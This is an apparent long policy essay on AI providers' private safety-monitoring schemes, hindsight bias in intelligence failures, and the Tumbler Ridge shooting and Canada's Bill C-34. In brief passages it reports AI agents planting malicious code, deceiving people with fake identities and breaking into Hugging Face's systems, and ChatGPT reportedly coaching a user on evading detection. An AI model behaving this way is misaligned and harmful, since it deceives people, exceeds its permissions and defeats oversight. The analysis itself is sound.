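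According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, EFS doesn't cover uploaded files, and some services, such as large batches of requests processed later, don't work under it. Its section headed "Retention regardless of arrangement" allows Anthropic to keep a flagged chat for up to two years even where a ZDR agreement applies. It is unclear how this fits with EFS, under which Anthropic is supposed to hold no text.

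### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system has similar parts. In the version for ZDR customers, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys.

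When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems, and can send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal or explain.

According to published accounts of EFS, the customer investigates, decides how to respond and reports to Anthropic, although Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply. Under PSP, OpenAI may restrict a customer based on a signal that none of its employees can check against the original conversation. If this happened to a hospital with a legitimate research programme, the hospital would have to give up some of its privacy to regain access.

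OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper that month. Both seem to have happened by late November. OpenAI's developer documentation lists ZDR with PSP as an arrangement that approved customers can set up, and refers readers to an appendix of the white paper. OpenAI calls the version on its own servers "Private Retention", formerly "Eyes Off".

The documentation also makes ZDR less firm than the August announcement suggested. OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR, and then keep that customer's text in encrypted logs that staff don't review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can impose "Safety Retention", under which employees may read whatever its classifiers flag. Whatever the customer's agreement, OpenAI keeps images that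 its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews them.

### When software reads and people don't

Both companies' promise that nobody reads the data applies only to people. Software scans all of it, as it did under the old ZDR agreements. The new systems also scan the same text again later and compare it with other text.

Whether it matters that a program does the reading instead of a person depends on why someone objects to being read. A program that scans messages and keeps no copy should hardly bother a user who dislikes the idea of a stranger laughing at their medical questions. But people who worry about being suspected, reported or cut off have nearly as much to fear from a program as from a person, and maybe more, because a program can read everything. OpenAI also learns something about a law firm, and perhaps about one of its clients, when the firm's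 account sets off a severe biology warning.

Encryption doesn't limit which subjects the software searches for either. Whoever writes the detection rules decides that, and could add fraud or political extremism to a system that began with pathogens. Customers in regulated industries might notice and object, but the protection would then come from contracts and bargaining power rather than the encryption.

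Some technical methods could make the promise easier to check. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, argues for them in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing processes data in a part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot look into. Remote attestation lets a machine prove to an outsider which software it is running. Together they could show customers that the program reading their records is the one they agreed to, and that it sends out only the agreed signal. Tetali lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because each new version of a detector is a new program that somebody has to inspect and approve.

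Gogia thinks such systems are entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying them. A white paper lets outsiders criticise a design, but they still have to trust the company that the running system matches it. Even if it does, the provider's ordinary servers process the customer's text in readable form while the model writes its answer. Metz reports that OpenAI is running early tests of "private inference", which would hide the text from the company during that step as well.

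### Older ideas for checking data without exposing it

Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues worked on this problem in 2020, before the 2026 dispute. They proposed "structured transparency", the idea that a system should let particular people learn particular facts from data and nothing more. An airport sniffer dog works in roughly this way, since it shows a guard whether a suitcase probably contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

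Trask and colleagues wanted such a system to hide the raw data and limit what anyone could infer from the result. They also wanted people to be able to check that the data and the result were genuine, and they wanted rules about who could change the arrangement. EFS and PSP do fairly well at hiding the raw data. Checking the result is harder, because the company that builds the detector can't look at the conversations the detector flags. Anthropic depends on customers to tell it which Safety Cases were false alarms, and OpenAI depends on customers who choose to appeal. This is a weakness because most alarms for behaviour as rare as weapons development will probably be false, and the companies cannot easily correct their detectors.

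Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many conversations without examining individuals. Clio, a tool Anthropic introduced in December 2024, uses a Claude model to summarise conversations, leaving out private details. It then groups similar summaries and gives each group a general description. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations, and Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, because someone could be identified from a very small group.

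Records of AI use can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam with similarly worded prompts, although no conversation broke its rules on its own. Anthropic could use the same method to notice that questions about a particular toxin had suddenly become common, or that a jailbreak was spreading from account to account. It could then strengthen a filter without learning who had asked.

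However, Clio is a poor tool for finding one person who is planning mass murder. The minimum group size that protects a patient with a rare disease also hides a would-be attacker who asks unusual questions, and lowering it to find the attacker would expose the patient. Aggregate analysis is valuable because a company can use it to find where its model's safeguards are failing, with little loss of privacy for users. But someone still has to look at a particular user's account to stop that user.

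### When the customer is the offender

EFS lets customers investigate their own alerts, which works well as long as the customer is honest. A bank wants to know if its credentials have been stolen, and a drug company wants to know if an employee is misusing its account. Their security teams also know things that Anthropic's reviewers would not, such as whether the person asking about a pathogen works in the vaccine department. Many firms also face legal limits on who may see client documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are already cleared to see them.

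A front company, a hostile government's laboratory or a small group of extremists with a business account would benefit from the same design. They would learn from the alert that their behaviour looked suspicious, and could experiment to find out what triggers it. They could then report that the flagged work was legitimate, and Anthropic could not open the transcripts to check. Trained people can be the ones a company worries about, as with the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026.

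Anthropic's own alert reduces this danger. If an account triggers repeated severe alerts, the company can act on their number and type, and the real-time filters continue to block individual answers. OpenAI's "Safety Retention" is a stronger remedy because it lets staff read flagged text from a customer they suspect. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, so a guilty customer could stop once warned.

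Storing every customer's records separately probably weakens detection in another way. Anthropic originally argued that the most sophisticated misuse spreads across sessions and accounts. An attacker who split requests evenly among accounts at three companies would leave a third of the evidence in each company's storage. The software might detect nothing suspicious in any of them unless it can combine its findings from all three, which would partly defeat the purpose of keeping customers separate.

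For now, the rules on who is eligible limit the damage. More than 100 customers helped to design EFS, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators treat as important to the global financial system. They are unlikely to be building biological weapons, and their main risks are thieves, rogue employees and agents that misbehave. The damage will grow if Anthropic extends the arrangement to small firms that it knows less well. Small firms may also have nobody to read the alerts. In Gogia's view, ZDR only moves the burden of investigating.

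Providers could keep a stricter rule for new or poorly verified business customers and reserve customer-first review for organisations with a security team and a verified identity. They could also state in advance which alerts a customer may clear by itself, such as those about stolen credentials but not those about repeated attempts to make a pathogen more dangerous.

### Firms and individuals get different protection

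None of this is available to people with ordinary accounts. Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans from ZDR, and OpenAI excludes ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. PSP is for eligible businesses and developers, and the EFS public beta is for eligible organisations.

AI companies sometimes have people read consumers' conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts from real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies, according to a 404 Media investigation summarised in International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. The contractors don't see usernames, and a filter first removes names and addresses, though OpenAI acknowledged that it can miss unusual identifying details. Each excerpt comes with a summary of the user's past conversations, which can include personal context and sometimes a location. The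 setting that permits this review is on by default, and some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret.

The difference depends more on bargaining power than on how sensitive the data is. A bank could threaten to leave, and had regulators behind it. A person who tells ChatGPT about an abortion or a suicidal brother has neither kind of leverage, though the conversation may be at least as private as a draft merger agreement. Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security firm Xcape, suggested to Global Security Mag that companies should treat data as a bailment, in which one party looks after another's property, as a garage does with a car. Providers would use the data only for the agreed purpose and then stop keeping it. McFarlane's proposal covers personal information as well as business records.

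There is a fair argument for treating personal accounts somewhat differently from company accounts. A company signs a contract and can be sued, whereas anyone can open a personal account within minutes under a false name. Customer-first review makes no sense for an individual, since it would mean asking a suspect to investigate themselves. To find a lone attacker among personal accounts, a provider will sometimes need one of its own employees to read what that person wrote.

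That reason doesn't justify letting contractors read unflagged conversations to improve the chatbot's tone. Providers could also give individuals several of the protections that businesses received. The version of PSP in which OpenAI stores encrypted text doesn't require customers to own any infrastructure, so in principle it could work for ChatGPT with the key on the user's phone. OpenAI would need a narrow exception that let it unlock flagged conversations. Simpler measures need no new technology. For example, Anthropic's June terms for businesses already combined deletion after 30 days with a small group of approved reviewers and a log of every conversation they opened.

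## Why missed warning signs lead to demands for more data

Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about attacks they feared. After a real disaster, the pressure to collect more data is usually stronger, because people can point to specific signs that somebody missed. The retrospective argument goes from those signs to a demand for more data in five steps.

1. A disaster happens.
2. Investigators go back through the records and find signs of it.
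3. The signs look obvious, so people conclude that someone should have prevented the disaster.
4. Officials blame the failure on missing data or missing powers.
5. Governments or companies collect more.

Officials often have little reason to blame missing data for missed warning signs. If investigators found the signs in an agency's files, the agency had already collected them. Sometimes data really was missing, because the signs were somewhere nobody was looking, such as in a notebook in the attacker's flat. An inquiry therefore has to establish who had each sign before the disaster and what they did with it.

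### Four ways to miss a warning

An agency can miss a warning sign because it never collected the information, because it had the information but nobody noticed the sign, because someone noticed it but did not pass it on, or because the right people received it and did not act. People who cite missed warnings as a reason to collect more data tend to treat all four failures as a shortage of data, but collecting more fixes only the first.

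The attacks of 11 September 2001, in which al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in the United States, followed several of these failures. The CIA knew by early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, had a US visa. It did not tell the FBI, and did not put him on a watchlist until 23 August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters about suspicious people training at Arizona flight schools, and proposed that the bureau list such schools and contact them. Headquarters did not act on the proposals before the attacks.

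More general warnings reached the top of the government. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told the 9/11 Commission that by late July 2001 the warnings could not have been any worse, according to *Staff Statement 10*. Yet domestic agencies never mobilised. They did not harden the borders, aim electronic surveillance at a domestic threat or warn the public, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the Commission's report. OpenAI had also already collected the data when it failed to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose account it had banned.

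An agency that overlooks warning signs needs better analysts or fewer irrelevant reports. If its staff notice signs but don't share them, it needs rules about who must tell whom. If its leaders hear the warning and do nothing, somebody needs the authority and the duty to decide. The 9/11 Commission proposed such remedies, including a single National Intelligence Director and a network for sharing information between agencies. The government also greatly expanded data collection. Data is probably easier to get than good judgment, and an agency that says it lacked powers sounds less culpable than one that ignored its own files.

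A better version of the argument is that more data might compensate for other failures, by giving analysts a second chance to find someone a colleague forgot to report. Officials defended the American telephone records programme partly on these grounds, so it is a good test of the argument.

### Why signs look obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it with three experiments in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

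In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups read the same passage plus a sentence giving a different one of the outcomes as the real one, so the sentence was false for three groups.

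Reading that an outcome had happened made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who did not know how the war ended gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. The reported outcome also changed how relevant the evidence seemed. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, and those who read of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.11. An inquiry that sorts old reports into important and unimportant ones is open to the same distortion.

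Telling students to ignore the outcome barely helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing it, but reading the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In the third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew it guessed a probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Investigators attempt much the same task when they ask what a reasonable official would have thought at the time.

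Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The successful study repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, the one closest to an official inquiry. The bias is probably real, but a shift of about ten points among students does not justify dismissing every criticism made after a disaster. Fischhoff also pointed out that people might be right to change some of their judgments, because an outcome can teach them which facts matter.

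In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff recalls that as a doctoral student he drew on Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941 had surprised a government that was reading Japanese cables. She distinguished signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the conflicting or mistaken information around them. The signals included decoded cables and ship movements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Wohlstetter thought there had been as much noise as signal, and the reports worth reading became obvious only after the attack.

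Wohlstetter's account explains how collecting more data can fail to help. Suppose an office receives ten useful reports among a thousand and then doubles everything it collects. It now has twenty useful reports among two thousand, but the same number of people to read them. New data helps if a larger share of it is useful, as when police obtain the phone records of someone they already suspect. Wohlstetter concluded that no amount of effort would bring certainty and that governments needed plans that worked without it.

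The 9/11 Commission quoted her work in *Foresight-and Hindsight* and warned that it was writing with "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight".

### The telephone records programme

From late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records included the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept each record for five years. Analysts could search for a number only after one of 22 officials found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The search returned that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had been in touch with 100 others, a single search could reach about a million numbers.

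The president authorised the collection himself until May 2006. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests in secret, then approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

The government repeatedly cited the case of the 9/11 hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar to defend its bulk collection of telephone records in court applications, lawsuits and briefings for Congress. The heads of the NSA and the FBI raised the case in testimony in June 2013. In early 2000 the NSA had listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, but it did not have the caller's number and did not know that he was in San Diego. Officials argued that with bulk telephone records, the government could have identified Mihdhar, arrested him and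 perhaps found the other hijackers.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest reply. The Board, an independent federal agency with members from both parties, had access to classified material. It agreed that the NSA had lacked the San Diego number but did not think the case justified the programme. The government already had enough information to find Mihdhar and had failed to share it. When he made the calls, he was living with a long-time FBI informant. He left the country in June 2000 and was able to return in 2001 because nobody had put him on a watchlist, and the CIA and the FBI missed four more chances to look for him that year.

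The NSA knew the safe house's phone number, so officials could have filled the gap by asking American telephone companies for any calls to or from that number, without collecting everyone's records.

Bulk data would not have given analysts much of a second chance either. Under the programme's rules, someone would still have had to become suspicious of the Yemeni number and search for it, and anyone that suspicious could have asked the telephone companies instead. Bulk collection would have saved some time, which could matter in an emergency, but Mihdhar spent months in the country in 2000.

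### What the programme found

The government gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board twelve success stories for its telephone records programme. In six of them, the programme mostly repeated what the FBI had learned by other means. For example, email monitoring exposed Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, and the telephone records added only one new number, that of an accomplice the FBI already knew about. In another five cases, searches indicated that a foreign plot had no American connection. This saved investigators some work, but the Board questioned whether it justified collecting the whole country's records.

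The remaining case concerned Basaaly Moalin, who lived in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his number and one in Somalia that it was tracking for its connection to the terrorist group Al Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation, and in 2013 a court convicted Moalin and three others of sending money to the group. The Board considered this the only time in seven years that the programme had helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect. But the FBI might have found Moalin without the programme, because it had investigated him before and his number was already linked to other investigations. Prosecutors did not charge any of the four with planning an attack.

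The Board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, or had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. Some officials replied that a burglar alarm or fire insurance is worth having even if nothing has happened yet. That is a reasonable point about rare disasters, since seven years without detecting a plot is weak evidence against a programme if there were no plots to detect. But there were plots to detect, and the programme gave no advance notice of the subway plot or of the attempts to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and Times Square in 2010.

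Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed the recommendation to end the programme. Chatbot conversations, unlike telephone records, may contain the plan itself, so the NSA's poor results do not prove that monitoring chats would fail. But the official list of the programme's successes did not hold up under the Board's review, which is a good reason to distrust such lists.

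In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next month, and bulk collection stopped that November. Telephone companies then kept their own records, and the NSA could request those connected to a specific suspect number. In 2018 the NSA deleted the records it had obtained through this narrower system, after finding that it had no right to receive some of them. It abandoned the system in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. The government had started bulk collection within weeks of the attacks, but ended it only after a leak, a court ruling and an act of Congress.

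### Gaps that were real

The retrospective argument is sometimes right. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier and received three vials. At the time, federal law placed almost no limits on who could obtain such organisms. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring the health department to regulate transfers of the most dangerous pathogens, and laboratories that sent or received them had to register.

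That law left another gap because it covered transfers but not possession. When someone posted letters containing anthrax in the autumn of 2001, killing five people, investigators had no complete list of the American laboratories that held the bacterium. A 2002 law required laboratories to register what they held. Better records might have shortened the investigation, but they probably would not have prevented the attack. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately and died before any trial.

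In both cases officials could say exactly which record was missing, and the new rules burdened a limited number of laboratories without requiring anyone to monitor what the public read about plague. Anthropic's case for 30-day retention has some of the same precision.

AI companies can also point to attacks they have found. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) describes a 2025 cyberattack in which hackers used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible. The misuse Anthropic reported blocking in September 2026 included cyberattacks and surveillance as well as the biological research. A company that never examined how people used its models would probably have missed much of this. These successes do not show whether Anthropic needed more data than it already had.

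### Counting the signs that led to nothing

Official inquiries begin with a disaster, so they mostly examine warnings that came true. To correct for this, a fair review would describe the missed sign without mentioning the outcome, then count how often the same sign appeared in earlier records and how often harm followed.

For the Phoenix memo, the sign would be "people of interest to the FBI are enrolling at flight schools", not "hijackers are learning to fly". Reviewers would need to know how many comparable warnings headquarters received that year and how much work each would have taken to pursue. If headquarters received 500 and one was right, the failure would look fairly forgivable, and an order to pursue all 500 might have taken agents away from better leads. (The share of alarms that prove correct, called the positive predictive value, tends to be tiny for very rare crimes.) If headquarters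 received only three, the failure would look much worse.

Counting the similar warnings an agency had can therefore make it look worse as well as better. The CIA can't have known of many al-Qaeda operatives with American visas, so it is hard to excuse its failure to report Mihdhar by saying the warning was lost among many others.

Reviewers could also borrow Fischhoff's design by mixing the attacker's file with those of similar people who did no harm, then asking analysts who do not know the outcome which ones they would pursue. This would be difficult after a famous attack, because the analysts would probably recognise the file. An AI company could do it quite easily with accounts its reviewers had flagged, if it removed the names and any details reported in the news. If the analysts did not pick out the attacker, the company would have little reason to think more files of the same kind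 would help.

### "Blinking red" in 2026

Commentators have begun to apply the language of 2001 to AI. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, borrowed Tenet's phrase in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) to write about AI systems that had acted in ways their makers did not intend. An Anthropic agent had tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and to trick a person into running it by using fake identities. A swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

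Easterly thinks officials had the information in 2001 but failed to put it together in a way that would make anyone act. She therefore wants AI companies and security officials to meet every week, pool what they know about incidents and near misses, and report to one White House official who has to decide what happens next. She does not ask for more monitoring of users. Her proposal addresses failures to notice, share or act on warnings, so it fits the history better than bulk collection did.

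Her evidence has the usual weakness of arguments from hindsight, because the cases she cites (the Challenger space shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident) are all disasters that followed a warning. She grants that not every warning deserves drastic action. But a council that must ask every week for the most dangerous plausible story will always hear one, and its members would need to count the ones that came to nothing.

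Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, also said that people should take evidence of AI acting on its own as seriously as the intelligence warnings before the 2001 attacks, according to *‘We need to slow down’* (The Indian Express, 2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and listed better flows of information among its priorities for policymakers.

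The data at issue is mostly about AI systems and the companies that run them, and collecting it is much less intrusive than monitoring users. OpenAI's slowness to recognise its own agents was a real gap, and a company can log everything its test agents do without recording anybody's private life. However, lawmakers may not treat the two kinds of monitoring separately, since the bills already before Congress cover both safety incidents and suspicious users.

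In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a March 2026 post on Windows on Theory, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity drew the opposite lesson from the years after 2001. The researcher hopes that the Patriot Act and the Snowden leaks taught Americans not to trade freedom for protection, and argues that two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and an enormous military budget make the country safe enough to keep its privacy. Those defences work against hostile states but would do very little against an engineered epidemic, so this part of the argument is weakest for the kind of harm people most often cite to justify monitoring AI users.

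## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the reporting of ChatGPT users to police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account over violent content without telling the police.

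The case became the main argument in Canada for requiring AI companies to report dangerous users. It is also a good test of the retrospective argument, because the company, journalists and an American court have revealed much of what OpenAI had on file.

### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI described what happened in a letter of 26 February from Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to the letter, an automated system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold at the time. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had also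 used a second account, which its system for catching people who return after a ban had missed, and shared it with the police.

The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the user's messages referred to gun violence and that OpenAI employees had discussed alerting Canadian police before deciding against it, according to BetaKit. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were excerpts from the chats. By its account, OpenAI closed the first account after the user discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly discussed weapons with her and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If the excerpts are accurate, the controls on the model also failed.

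Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits. McIntyre reports that the suits allege two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. No court has ruled on this allegation. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold.

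The public may soon be able to read the chats. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered their release, with narrow redactions for tactical advice about weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation as reasons to keep them sealed. The judge replied that the police had not asked her to seal the chats, the province opposed sealing them, and nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

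### A decision not to refer

The first account is a clear case of one of the four ways to miss a warning, in which someone notices a sign but doesn't pass it on. OpenAI collected the messages, its software flagged them, its staff read them, and the company considered them serious enough for a ban. Longer retention or wider scanning would have made no difference in June 2025.

The second account is a better reason to collect more data. OpenAI held those conversations too, but did not know that they came from someone it had banned. To recognise a returning user, a company has to keep information about the people it bans, such as a phone number or payment details. This is an argument for more user-level monitoring, but only of people whom reviewers have already judged dangerous enough to ban.

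OpenAI's decision not to report the user might look worse now than it did in June 2025. Geist, who opposes mandatory reporting, told BetaKit that the company's high standard for referrals sounded "quite reasonable". He agreed that reporting the user would have been good in hindsight, but added that "hindsight's hindsight". Fischhoff's experiments support Geist's caution, and they also weaken OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the same account today, because the people who gave that assurance knew the user had gone on to kill eight people.

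The two reviewers' alleged recommendation would be much better evidence, because they would have made it in June 2025, before the shooting, when hindsight could not have influenced them. If the plaintiffs prove it, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the danger became visible only afterwards. It would still matter how often reviewers recommended calling the police about people who then did nothing.

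O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had worked with experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria for referrals, which seems to put at least part of the change before the shooting. The company may therefore have already had looser rules, and a file on the shooter's banned account that met them, before the attack. The letter does not date the change precisely enough to be sure. Either way, rechecking old bans whenever the rules change would take little work and no new data.

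### Whether a referral would have helped

The police already knew the shooter. Dwayne McDonald, who commands the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, in British Columbia, said that officers had visited the home repeatedly over several years because of concerns about her mental health, and had sometimes detained her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. They had also taken firearms from the house a couple of years earlier and returned them after a successful court petition, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026) reports that the courts have sealed documents that could explain why.

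Where the guns came from is still unclear. In February McDonald said the police had never seized the two firearms they believed the shooter had used. In October *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (The Canadian Press, 2026) described an American court complaint about weapons that may have been used, one of which the RCMP had once confiscated. The complaint charges a man in Washington state with conspiring with the shooter for months. An FBI agent swore that the man had told officers she stole guns from the family's safe and hid them in her room. The charge has not been proven. In late September the RCMP's commissioner was still withholding details of the firearms because the investigation was active (Bronskill, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*, 2026).

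A referral could have brought together facts that were alarming mainly in combination. The police knew about repeated mental health crises and guns in the home. OpenAI knew that the user had written about violence and, if Mother Jones is right, about attacking a particular place. An officer who knew all this would have had good reason to go back to the house and ask about the guns. This resembles the failure over Khalid al-Mihdhar, where the CIA and the FBI each had part of the relevant information.

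Even a referral might not have prevented the shooting. Officers had already visited many times, taken her to hospital and returned the family's guns. A report in June 2025, eight months before the attack, might have led only to another visit and assessment. She might also have told the police she was joking or writing fiction, and they might have had no grounds to hold her.

A referral would probably have improved the chances of preventing the attack, but nobody can say by how much. It would also have had little downside, since the police already had concerns about the attacker. Most referrals from chatbot companies would be harder to judge, because the officers receiving them would usually have no file on the person and no quick way to tell a threat from a dark joke.

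### A lower threshold and a second look at old cases

OpenAI kept the phrase "imminent and credible", but its reviewers have moved from looking for signs of planning to applying the more flexible criteria, which don't require a stated target, means or date. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use.

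Solomon objected that he had seen no detailed plan for carrying out the commitments (BetaKit, *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). In March he asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to review every message the company had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Altman later apologised to the victims for the company's failure to alert the police.

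Solomon's office told Narcity that by September OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had undertaken a review of past cases. The office called it "premature" to say these steps were sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, was still reviewing the company's practices.

The review of past cases could show how many similar warnings led to nothing, a question official inquiries usually neglect. OpenAI could publish, without names, how many accounts it had flagged, how many met the new criteria, and how many of those users the police later found to be dangerous. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new threshold leads police to a few more attackers or mostly to harmless people.

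Another drawback of the review is that OpenAI would give the police the names of users whose messages it had already read and decided not to report. Some of them wrote those messages up to a year earlier, when the company's rules were different. Reporting may be justified for a user who described a plan to kill, but it is harder to justify for a teenager who wrote something ugly on a bad night and never repeated it.

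Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects that more people will be wrongly flagged as OpenAI tightens its system. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automatic reporting of child pornography caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath, and that innocent people struggled to get off no-fly lists. Any system that has to distinguish role-play and fantasy from serious plans will sometimes make mistakes.

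Leyton-Brown does not object in principle to a company watching conversations and reacting when a user crosses a line, but he thinks society should regulate how it does so. He also wants companies to build a separate system for detection because, he says, a chatbot only carries on the conversation and does not, as a psychiatrist would, form an opinion of the person while they talk.

### What Bill C-34 would require

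The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to publish a digital safety plan disclosing the criteria and processes, "if any", that they use to decide whether to notify the police about content suggesting a risk of death or serious injury. It would not require them to report users to the police, although many people had expected it to after ministers threatened in February to legislate unless OpenAI changed its approach. Geist, in *Everything All At Once* (2026), welcomed the disclosure requirement as the transparency he had asked for.

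The plan would also include statistics on the notifications a company makes. These figures seem to leave out accounts that staff considered reporting but did not, as happened with Van Rootselaar's in June 2025. A company could therefore repeat that mistake without its published numbers showing it. Parliament could fix this by requiring companies to count the cases that reviewers escalated and managers turned down.

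A second provision requires the service to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The duty is more like a control on the model than monitoring of users, because software could stop the exchange without keeping a record or knowing who the user is. It would help users who state their intentions but do little about those who hide them.

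Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) says companies would have no general duty to search for harmful content. But a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless something examines what users write. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a commentary on the website of a Canadian civil-liberties group, predicts that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor conversations and disclose them to the police. The prediction about monitoring is plausible, but the one about disclosure is weaker because the bill sets no penalty for failing to refer a user to the police. The pressure to refer users comes mainly from ministers and lawsuits.

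A statutory review would assess the disclosure rules and recommend whether to require companies to notify the police. Geist describes a review after five years, while DLA Piper describes a review of the whole Act within three years and every five years after that.

The bill is still some way from becoming law. The House of Commons debated it in October, and the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). On 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, but even after the bill passes, the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, is expected to take 18 months to set up, and many details depend on regulations that do not yet exist.

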